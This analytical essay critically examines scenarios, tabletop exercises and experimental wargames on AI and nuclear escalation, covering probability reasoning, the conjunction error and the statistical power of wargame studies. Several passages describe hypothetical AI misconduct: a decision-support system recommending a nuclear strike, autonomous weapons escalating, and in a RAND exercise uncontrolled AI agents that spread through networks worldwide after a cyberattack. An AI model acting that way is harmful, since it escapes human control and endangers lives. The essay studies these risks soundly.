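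The biggest gap comes at 07:55. The Americans built their system for logistics, cyber operations and other non-lethal work, and Johnson does not explain how it came to recommend a nuclear strike. In his next sentence the nuclear exchange is already over. He never shows the president reading the recommendation, questioning it or deciding to follow it, although that decision is what a claim about AI and nuclear use most needs to explain.

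Johnson concludes that his scenarios support the view that small conflicts between nuclear states carry a real risk of nuclear war, but they can't, because he chose the ending. He concedes that this kind of work uses unfalsifiable hypotheses and is prone to groupthink. He also doesn't compare his scenario with the same morning without AI, as his hypothesis requires. Human analysts might have misread the moving launchers too.

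The scenario is still useful as a description of how escalation could happen. Two decision-support systems each classify the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, and each recommendation leads to new activity that the other system can misclassify. Engineers could test part of this mechanism by running such a system on records of past military exercises and counting how often it reports an attack.

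The nuclear step in Johnson's second scenario has somewhat more evidence behind it. China detonates a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii as a signal, and Johnson cites a 2022 wargame whose organisers concluded that China might make a limited nuclear demonstration in a war over Taiwan. Wargames have their own problems as evidence, but this support comes from people other than Johnson.

Some writers mix fact and supposition. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, an article on sudden jumps from low-level conflict to strategic crisis, includes several "What if" questions, such as what would happen if social media and cyberattacks could together remove a country's political leadership. The article also describes a real forgery. After American army vehicles collided in Lithuania during a NATO exercise, someone circulated a fake image suggesting that they had killed a local child.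 The incident is good evidence that people will try forgeries like this in peacetime. But Lithuania's defence minister publicly called the image a deliberate attempt to discredit the allies, and the article reports no resulting crisis.

### Why detail persuades

Johnson dates the war in his scenario to 12 December 2030 in one paragraph and to 14 June in another. The slip is harmless because his argument doesn't depend on the date. It doesn't depend on most of the clock times either, which make the events easier to picture but no more likely.

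Adding detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it, because two events together are never more probable than either one alone. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction error.

In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

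The geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. They rated the pair more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although it cannot be more likely, because every future with both events includes a suspension.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. The result also doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The people who considered the suspension alone may have forgotten that an invasion of Poland could cause one, in which case their estimate was too low. The answers to another pair of questions fit this explanation. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the probability of the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. This gap was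 smaller than the one between the suspension estimates, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this was because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

Their main explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. If Soviet tanks are already in Warsaw, a break in relations seems quite likely, and this raises people's estimate of the two events happening together. Johnson's readers face the same problem at 07:50. If Beijing has just received a warning that a disarming attack is minutes away, a Chinese first strike seems natural. But readers can easily mistake the likelihood of that one step for the likelihood of the whole war.

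Adding a sentence to a scenario can make it more convincing but less probable. Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) opens with another version of the flash war. A review published by the Arms Control Association calls the account "gripping" and the book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. This praise may be deserved, but it has no bearing on how likely the flash war is.

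Knowing about the conjunction error is only a limited help in avoiding it. *Burdensome Details*, a forum essay that discusses the Istanbul experiment, argues that people may correct themselves when they see the shorter and longer versions side by side but still keep the underlying habit. Readers of a published scenario almost never have the shorter version to compare it with.

### What comes easily to mind

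People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested this with five consonants, including K. Of 152 people, 105 thought that most of the five appeared more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter.

There are hardly any examples of nuclear war to recall, so people have to imagine how one might start. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a single compelling scenario can make the event seem probable and make it harder to think of scenarios that end differently. They thought, for example, that a film about an accidental nuclear war had left many viewers more worried than before. They had not tested this in an experiment and were appealing to their readers' experience. There is better evidence on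 more ordinary dangers. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people consistently exaggerated how often some causes of death occur, and they named heavy exposure and memorability among the possible reasons.

Describing the same event in more detail can have a similar effect. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Psychologists call this unpacking. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), found that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

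In their model, each description has a certain amount of support in a person's mind, and the judged probability is

support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative).

Suppose that "this crisis leads to nuclear war" has a support of 1 and "this crisis ends without nuclear war" has a support of 9. The judged probability of war is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. Someone then reads about three particular routes to war, each with a support of 0.6. The support for war rises to 1.8 and its judged probability to 1.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 17 per cent, although the crisis has not changed. If they then read about several ways the crisis could end peacefully, and this raises the support for peace from 9 to 15, the judged probability of war falls to about 11 per cent. This invented example shows why a collection of scenarios that all end in war is likely to distort its readers' judgement.

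Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. The more effort these experts put into imagining how history could have gone differently, the greater the risk that they gave too much probability to too many alternatives. Experts strongly committed to one theory had the opposite fault and tended to reject the idea that events could easily have turned out otherwise.

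Lebow's own later work also risks overestimation. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow (2023) argues that a rigorous study of what might have happened shows that the risks of unintended escalation were higher than people generally assume. That may be right, but the method can inflate such estimates. Lebow also reasonably points out that war planning and arms-control proposals already depend on imagined futures, so governments cannot avoid scenarios altogether.

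### Multiplying links and adding routes

A good story can seem more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps helps to correct for this. The route from the drone strike on State A's radar to nuclear use has five steps: the crisis, the incident, blame, a response before attribution, and nuclear use. If each step has a probability of 0.3, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole route is 0.3 to the power of 5, or 0.24 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.5, the total is 3.1 per cent.

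That is a thirteenfold difference from a modest change in the probability of each link. It would be hard to show that the chance of A's leaders blaming B is 0.3 rather than 0.5, so a single figure for the whole route would be far too precise. The estimate also depends on when it is made. Once the crisis has begun and the drone has hit the radar, only three links remain, and at 0.3 each they give a probability of 2.7 per cent.

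Even if this sum makes the story look far-fetched, the risk isn't necessarily negligible, because a nuclear war could start in many ways. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a probability of 0.24 per cent, their total is 2.4 per cent, which most governments would find alarming even though each route is very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that people who judge probability through scenarios tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many separately unlikely ways.

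Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, studied a closely related mistake. In their first experiment, 390 people read that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read about one kind of flea, some about seven kinds, and others about seven kinds with a separate probability for each, such as 8 per cent, adding up to 58. The people who saw the separate probabilities judged infection less likely, even though they had also seen the total. The same thing happened in further experiments.

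A list of routes to nuclear war can therefore mislead readers. It is likely to make war seem more probable if it gives no numbers, but putting a small probability beside each route may make war seem less probable. Readers may then need reminding that the small probabilities add up to a larger one.

Sceptics can also misuse multiplication by splitting a link into smaller steps. Someone could split "A's leaders blame B" into finding the wreckage, tracing its parts and convincing the president, and give each step a probability of 50 per cent, which would make the link's probability only 12.5 per cent. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that A's leaders blame B without any wreckage.

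Correlation between links also affects a scenario's probability. Suppose there is an even chance that A and B's leaders already believe war is coming. If they do, the last three links have a probability of 0.5 each, and if they don't, 0.1 each. Each link's average probability is 0.3, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7 per cent. The correct figure is the average of 12.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which is 6.3 per cent. A single decision-support system that influences both the blame and the response could create the same kind of correlation. Correlation can also reduce the risk, for example if the attack on the radar frightens both governments into being more careful.

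### Writing the story in which the crisis ends

These errors suggest a way to read any scenario. The reader first lists the steps the outcome depends on, leaving out incidental details such as clock times. The reader then weighs the evidence for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Finally, the reader writes an equally detailed story in which the crisis ends and compares it with the original.

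The other story for Johnson's flash war might go like this. At 07:20 the American system recommends a show of force. An officer at Indo-Pacific Command remembers that the same Chinese launchers left their base for an exercise last month and were back by evening. At 07:25 the White House asks for another satellite pass before sending a bomber. At 07:40 the Chinese system reports unusually heavy American communications. A general in Beijing thinks the sunken drone explains them and has someone telephone the Americans. By 09:00 both governments have issued angry statements.

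The peaceful version has no more evidence behind it than Johnson's, and having two versions does not make the chance of war one in two. Comparing them is useful because it shows where they diverge. The American system gives the same advice at 07:20 in both, but people act differently in the next five minutes. The most useful evidence would therefore be about how often leaders act on a warning before anyone has confirmed it. The comparison also shows that Johnson left out what the president says at 07:55, which a writer of the peaceful version would have to decide.

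Two stories are very few, but software can now produce many more. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think-tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running a language model through structured nuclear crises hundreds of times. Keay rightly presents this as exploration rather than prediction. A large set of generated stories may include routes to nuclear use that one author would miss, but the share of stories that end that way is not the probability of nuclear war.

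The peaceful version of the drone and radar scenario has a partial precedent in the 2024 attack on the Armavir radar, which led to Russian threats but not to nuclear use. Someone writing the version that ends in nuclear war should explain what would be different next time, such as a drone that nobody can identify, and give evidence that the difference would change the leaders' decision.

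## Tabletop exercises with human players in machine-speed crises

A scenario writer decides what every government does. In an exercise with human players, the organisers write the start of a crisis and the players decide how to respond, sometimes in ways the organisers didn't expect. But the organisers still control what the players know, and usually the consequences of the players' decisions, so much of the result can come from the organisers' choices.

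### From the brief to the debrief

The players first read a brief on the crisis and their country's part in it. In a Hoover Institution brief (2023), Chinese militia boats manoeuvre so close to American warships that they risk a collision, and Chinese fighters repeatedly lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. The players play either whole governments or individual officials.

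The Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies (APCSS, 2021) describes games about the Korean nuclear crisis that took most of a week. Each had 11 or 12 players representing six countries. They learned about the game on Monday, set their objectives on Tuesday, played on Wednesday and discussed the results on Friday. Every action went through arguments, counter-arguments and adjudication.

Adjudication means deciding what each move in a wargame leads to. It can follow fixed rules or rely on umpires' judgement, which wargamers call free adjudication. Prussian officers used free adjudication in the nineteenth century. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a recent teaching game that returned to this method, with AI helping the staff write detailed replies to the students' moves.

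Between moves, the organisers give players new information, such as a report that missile launchers have left their base. In the debrief, players explain their decisions, and each team can find out how the others interpreted its actions.

### How to play a crisis that moves faster than the players

In a machine-speed crisis, automated systems act within seconds or minutes, but players need time to read, argue and agree. In 2019, the Army War College asked two dozen officers and civilian experts how to demonstrate what AI might do for commanders. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) describes the basic problem as simulating something smarter than the person running the simulation.

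Organisers can slow the game clock so that an hour of discussion represents a few minutes of crisis. This gives players time to think properly, but it removes the time pressure that is supposed to make AI dangerous. Giving players only a few real minutes restores that pressure, but the organisers then need an equally rushed group without AI for comparison.

Players can also decide in advance how much freedom to give their weapons. The organisers then work out what the weapons do to each other and tell the players what happened once it is too late to intervene. This is probably the closest to what real leaders would face, but the organisers need to know how two sets of autonomous weapons would behave in combat, and there is very little experience to go on.

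Another option is to write the AI into the rules. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop wargame so that some combat vehicles could fight by themselves or by remote control. They ran one baseline game and one with AI. Players often used the robots as bait, which is evidence of how those players behaved, whereas how well the robots fought depended largely on the rules.

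### The RAND wargame of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, reported a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published an account of the moves later that year.

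China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but more of its forces had human crews. The United States and Japan left decisions to people but had machines do more of the fighting.

China began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their warships' missile defences set to work fully autonomously, and China only watched.

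China next attempted a blockade, and its AI sent a single destroyer to one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it, and it failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the war.

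China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended. The American players said that if it had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and the study was about conventional conflict. Its relevance to nuclear war depends on whether such a conflict could turn nuclear.

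Wong and colleagues concluded that players changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to signal resolve. This seems a doubtful signal, because an opponent cannot easily see a software setting on someone else's ship. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

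They thought escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. Machine decisions give people less chance to intervene, and deaths create pressure to retaliate. The American and Japanese arrangement was less escalatory, but it let China decide when to escalate.

The study also reports that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game, but it is hard to find where this happened in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account. In that account, the conflict grew because of two problems that could also arise in a slow war: the Americans could not work out what the blockade was for, and the Chinese may have thought it fairly safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft.

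Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, argues more directly about speed in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government that fears sudden defeat by fast weapons has a reason to strike first. Weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might also attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an offer to talk. These arguments are sensible, but they are not observations of what players did.

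RAND's game was based on the AI of its day, which was fast, narrow and poor at understanding people. A current language model could at least give an admiral several explanations for a blockade by one destroyer. It might pick the wrong one, but that would be a different failure from the one in the game.

### A cyberattack that could have come from anyone

RAND's later exercises are the closest evidence from human players on catalytic escalation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months starting in spring 2025, in which different players faced nearly the same crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, 11 of them in the last session, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

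The players acted as senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the scenario, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

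Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Who attacked | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war, respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |
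| Not yet known | Protect infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles |

Players saw that they could not do all of this. A government that has just mobilised against China will struggle to get Chinese help a few days later. Once they knew about the AI agents, players in every session wanted to counterattack. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wished they already had a back channel to Beijing.

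In the story of the drone and the radar, these sessions cover the third and fourth links, blame and a response before attribution. They support the third fairly well, because they show how much can depend on whom a government blames. The evidence on the fourth is weaker. Smith and colleagues report what players would do if they knew the attacker, but not how many would have moved against China while still guessing who was responsible. Their closest evidence is that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses. Nobody played China, so the sessions could not test whether it would misread an American mobilisation or retaliate. The report describes no nuclear use.

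Running the exercise four times makes it less likely that one unusual group produced the result, but it cannot correct for the influence of the scenario itself. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and invited the players to discuss attribution, so their finding that attribution was a key need is unsurprising. The finding that the players' responses were incompatible is more informative, because the players could have settled on one response that suited every attacker.

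### Two exercises on AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think-tank, has held two exercises that put AI inside the nuclear command system, which neither RAND study did. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) asked players to advise a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The rounds covered, in order, adopting AI, competing with a rival's AI, combining data, supporting decisions, attacks on the decision-support system, and targeting.

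Players trusted human sources of advice more than machines, although they also discussed the danger of overtrust. They had few objections to CasX, an algorithm meant to reduce casualties, but were much more divided over DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Although players distrusted many of the systems, they were willing to leave them on during the crisis to measure their accuracy. Some were happy to test a system in a crisis but not to use it. That distinction may be hard to maintain when a worried official can see the system's answer.

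The result is some evidence against the idea that officials will believe whatever a machine tells them. But these players were hearing about imaginary systems for the first time, and AI researchers were in the room to point out the systems' weaknesses. An officer who has used a real system for two years and seldom seen it fail could behave differently. Wehsener and colleagues accept that familiarity may reduce distrust. They are less careful when they write that their interviews, panels and exercise "validated many well-established risks". The players' worries about poisoned data show that they knew about the risk, but do not establish that it is large.

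The Institute for Security and Technology's second event, in April 2025, brought about 60 people to Washington, including serving officials and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) sets out four imagined worlds that differ in how much AI is used in nuclear command and how strong international rules are. Groups discussed what each world would mean for warning, targeting and decision support. The event was closer to an expert workshop than to a game, because participants made no moves and had no opponents.

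In one world's invented history, AI hallucinations had already brought countries close to nuclear use in Ukraine and Taiwan. In another's, AI systems had raised false alarms in several nuclear states. Participants were urged not to "fight the scenario", and their question sheet included questions about the risks of false positives and of relying too much on AI. Any participants who named false alarms as a danger were therefore partly repeating the exercise materials.

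The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) quotes the institute's head, Philip Reiner, on its finding that people who operate nuclear command systems distrust powerful new tools and the data behind them. Reiner still expects AI to spread gradually into warning, planning and communications. Because so many practitioners were involved, his account is useful testimony about how adoption is going, but it does not show how the same people would act in a crisis.

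### Games with a working AI

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against an actual language model. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Each turn, the NATO players had half an hour to agree on a response by majority.

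Some players said that the speed of the AI's replies kept them under constant pressure. The AI was actually faster than the players, so the organisers didn't have to simulate its speed. But the players also had a half-hour deadline, which may explain some of the pressure, and no comparison group faced human opponents with the same deadline. It is also unclear how real time corresponded to crisis time. According to one passage in the report, the whole game covered about 24 hours, but according to another, each turn did.

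When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged misleading film of the incident and sent underwater craft to deter another attempt. Its response split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who wanted restraint. The AI never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia thought it more measured than the Kremlin, which Wolfe plausibly attributes to its instructions, since they penalised escalation. For that reason, the game is not evidence that AI makes a crisis calmer.

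The National Security Institute had earlier let an AI play the American side. In its *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced a human National Security Council in one game and an AI version in another. The team backed down against the humans, but against the AI it decided to attack the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The institute suggests that the AI seemed eager to avoid a confrontation and the humans readier to fight, though it accepts that other factors may have contributed.

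This may be right, but two games are too few to show it. If the AI made no difference and China's players attacked half the time, whoever they faced, they would still attack the AI and back down against the humans in one pair of games out of four. Separating an effect like this from chance requires repeating the game many times with random assignment.

### When the organisers supply the result

In some wargames, the organisers write the escalation into the scenario. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a wargame whose scenario had Russia move into a Baltic state and then make limited use of nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. This was reasonable because the organisers wanted to study how such a war might end, but it means the game is not evidence that Russia would act this way.

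The effect of adjudication on a game's result is harder to spot. Suppose State A's players in a game about the drone and the radar refuse to retaliate and ask for more evidence. The organisers then announce that A's automated air defences have malfunctioned and shot down one of State B's aircraft. B's players hit back, and the report says that AI caused inadvertent escalation. B's players chose to hit back, but the organisers supplied the malfunction that the report presents as a finding.

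RAND's 2020 game has a milder version of this problem. Somebody had to decide that China's AI would blockade Japan with a single destroyer, so the Americans' confusion, though presumably genuine, was a response to a person's idea of how a machine might behave.

The information that players receive can matter just as much. The Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* describes a 2014 game about a war in East Asia in which China moved ballistic missile submarines into the Bohai Sea to signal resolve. The American players missed the signal because they received no intelligence about the move. Real governments miss signals too, but here the outcome depended on what the game allowed American intelligence to see.

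Organisers have begun to use software for some of the work in these exercises. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot game that tested language models as umpires, as assistants to the players and as players themselves. A model may be more consistent than a tired human umpire, but any assumptions about escalation built into the model would affect every result.

Players bring their own expectations to a wargame. *The Coming Storm*, a report on crisis games from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that most participants felt a pull to escalate in every scenario, although they expected to gain little from it. Leaders in a real war might feel the same pull. But people who have given up a day to play a wargame may also want something to happen, and they won't have to live with the consequences of escalating.

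A reader can guard against these problems by checking whether a player, the prepared script or an umpire caused each rise in violence. Only the rises caused by players are evidence of how people behave. This check requires a record of the moves, which many short reports leave out.

### What a single play is good for

Like workshops, exercises can uncover mechanisms but don't measure how often they occur. Panda and Reddie argue that a game played once or twice is valuable for showing how and why players reach their decisions, as well as what they decide. A single game can show that informed people find a route to escalation conceivable. The Chinese team's attack in the 2024 game suggests that a cautious AI adviser could make a crisis more dangerous, because its visible caution could invite aggression. A later experiment could test this.

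This standard is low, since informed people can conceive of many things. A route is worth more if the players found it themselves and others can check its steps. The attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft in RAND's 2020 game meet these conditions better than the claim about speed does. Researchers could ask whether officials are more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and whether the drone's owner considers the loss as minor as the attacker does.

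Exercises can also reveal questions the players failed to ask. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that a good game leads people to insights they had not thought of. Wong cites the economist and wargamer Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Other people in the room may think of some of those things.

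In the institute's 2023 exercise, the policy specialists distrusted the AI systems but could not tell which of them were technically realistic. A technical expert pointed out that the same software would be much more dangerous if officials treated an attack it suggested as a verified conclusion rather than an idea to check. Wehsener and colleagues thought the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers.

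In all four of RAND's cyberattack sessions, players responded to the spreading AI agents with plans that required coordination with companies and foreign governments. Players in only one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed for that coordination.

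## Wargames run as experiments

The National Security Institute's two games about Taiwan were too few to show whether facing an AI made the players representing China more aggressive. An experimental wargame can test for such an effect because its organisers run the same game many times and vary one factor at random.

### Coins, control groups and what they cost

Suppose researchers recruit 60 teams to play State A's leaders after the drone strike on the radar. They toss a coin for each team to decide whether an AI system or human analysts will tell it that State B probably sent the drone. The wording is the same in both cases. The teams advised by human analysts are the control group. Without them, a researcher who saw half of the teams advised by AI order a strike would not know whether that was more than usual.

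If players chose their own advisers, the people who like AI might also be the people who like to act fast, and the results would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the players' own tendencies. Random assignment removes that link on average, but a small experiment can still end up with unbalanced groups. With four teams, two of them hawkish, an even random split puts both hawkish teams in the same group one time in three. With 60 teams, a serious imbalance is much less likely.

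In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) add some practical requirements. Organisers must be able to repeat the game exactly, record players' actions without relying on someone's notes, and offer players options that could count against the organisers' hypothesis as well as for it.

These rules make games less realistic. Organisers usually replace real countries with invented ones, free discussion with a menu of options, and umpires with fixed rules. Many also leave out the live opponent, because the opponent's moves would lead each team into a different crisis. Letchford and colleagues accept that their game lacks the battlefield realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game offers. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging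 play. Without an opponent to strike back, for example, players face weaker consequences for their actions and find it easier to order an air strike.

### Twenty-nine players and a scripted rival

In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS reports the results of two exercises it ran in early 2023 on how knowledge about a rival's AI affects a crisis. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

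CSIS randomly assigned the players to two conditions and put the groups in separate rooms. Everyone got the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Players in one condition also received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while those in the other learned only that Purple had AI, not how much Purple relied on it. The players did not know that Purple was following a script and would escalate in every round whatever they did.

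In round one, a diplomatic and military standoff, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which had six levels of severity each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. In round two, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's forces it should target, such as sensors, communications or weapons. In round three, Purple struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green retaliated.

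Players in the two conditions did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose in round one, the average severity of those responses, or what they wanted to attack. They also gave similar answers when CSIS asked how likely their military responses were to cause nuclear escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). After the attack on Green's radars, players in both conditions mainly expected further conventional strikes on their nuclear forces.

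Military responses differed significantly in round three. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and talked about leaving Purple a way out. Players who did not know about it chose stronger attacks, still without nuclear weapons, and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate". Oddly, the players who knew about the AI talked more about the danger of a limited nuclear strike, even though they chose weaker attacks.

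CSIS reads the similarities as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The design cannot support this, because the rival had AI in both conditions. The conditions differed in whether players knew about it. If the mere presence of AI had made every player more aggressive, the comparison would not have detected the effect, because aggression would have risen in both conditions. CSIS suggests that future games should include a rival without AI.

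The games tested one plausible mechanism, that leaders act differently when they cannot tell what the other side's machines will do. The players had no AI adviser and faced no deadlines set by the speed of machines, so the games did not test the effects of too much trust in AI or of time pressure.

### How much 29 people can reveal

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Splitting the CSIS players evenly would put 14 in one condition and 15 in the other. With groups that small and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a study has 80 per cent power only for differences of about one standard deviation or more.

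The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the players' risk ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the two conditions' average ratings would have to differ by about a point for a study of this size to be likely to detect the difference. On CSIS's scale, one point separates the risk of conventional strikes on nuclear forces from the risk of a limited nuclear attack. The study would miss a half-point difference about three times out of four. Even if the two averages had been identical, the data would still have been compatible with a true difference of up to about three-quarters of a point in either direction.

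This calculation is too generous because it treats each player's answer as independent evidence. The CSIS players discussed the crisis in their rooms before choosing, so one persuasive former officer could sway half the players in a room. Counting their votes separately would then count one person's idea several times.

A standard formula corrects for this:

effective number of players = actual number ÷ (1 + (players per group − 1) × within-group correlation).

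The within-group correlation is 0 if players in the same room answer no more alike than players in different rooms, and 1 if everyone in a room gives the same answer. If the 29 players were split across two exercises with two rooms each, there were about seven players per room. With a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess but not an extreme one, they gave about as much information as 10 independent players (29 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.3)). With five on each side of a comparison, a study can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations.

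The round-one choices show how this can mislead. Players who knew about Purple's AI picked responses of middling severity 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for players who did not know. CSIS suggests that the second group was probing its rival. These percentages imply about 77 choices. If the choices were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made up to three choices, after talking to everyone else in the room, so the true figure is probably much higher.

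The same doubt applies to the stronger attacks in round three. If knowledge of the AI made no difference and one room in each exercise happened to be more aggressive, the uninformed room would be the more aggressive one in both exercises a quarter of the time. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the conditions. If none of the six differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

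The result could still be true, but this evidence doesn't establish it. It fits what the players said, and others could test the specific prediction it suggests, that leaders who don't understand a rival's AI will strike harder with conventional weapons. The finding of no difference in perceived nuclear risk is even weaker, because the games could have missed quite a large difference.

### The International Crisis Wargame

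Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a much larger experiment on a different technology. They ran the game between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players, including naval officers, students, nuclear specialists, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state. The players formed 115 teams of about four to six, and each team acted as a national cabinet and wrote a single plan. For the main results, the researchers compared teams, so the sample size is 115 and is not inflated by players who influenced one another.

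The cabinets governed Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, it invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the teams learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams ticked their choices on a list of 16 actions and explained their plans in writing. They had no live opponent and never found out what their plans led to.

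Each team's intelligence described an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that Other State had such a weapon against the team. Schneider and colleagues made the weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect in the game, they could be fairly confident that a weaker one wouldn't either.

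None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, which 97 teams played, nine did.

| What the team had in scenario 2 | Teams (approximate) | Nuclear use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 23 | 21% | 7–44% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 11% | 2–30% |
| Vulnerability only | 22 | 0% | 0–15% |
| Neither | 24 | 0% | 0–14% |

The percentages correspond to five exploit-only teams and three teams with both, which leaves one of the nine unaccounted for. The intervals are wide because so few teams used nuclear weapons. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance, which alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for a difference between teams with and without an exploit is much stronger. If the exploit made no difference, there would be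 less than a 0.5 per cent chance that all eight of those nuclear strikes came from teams that had it.

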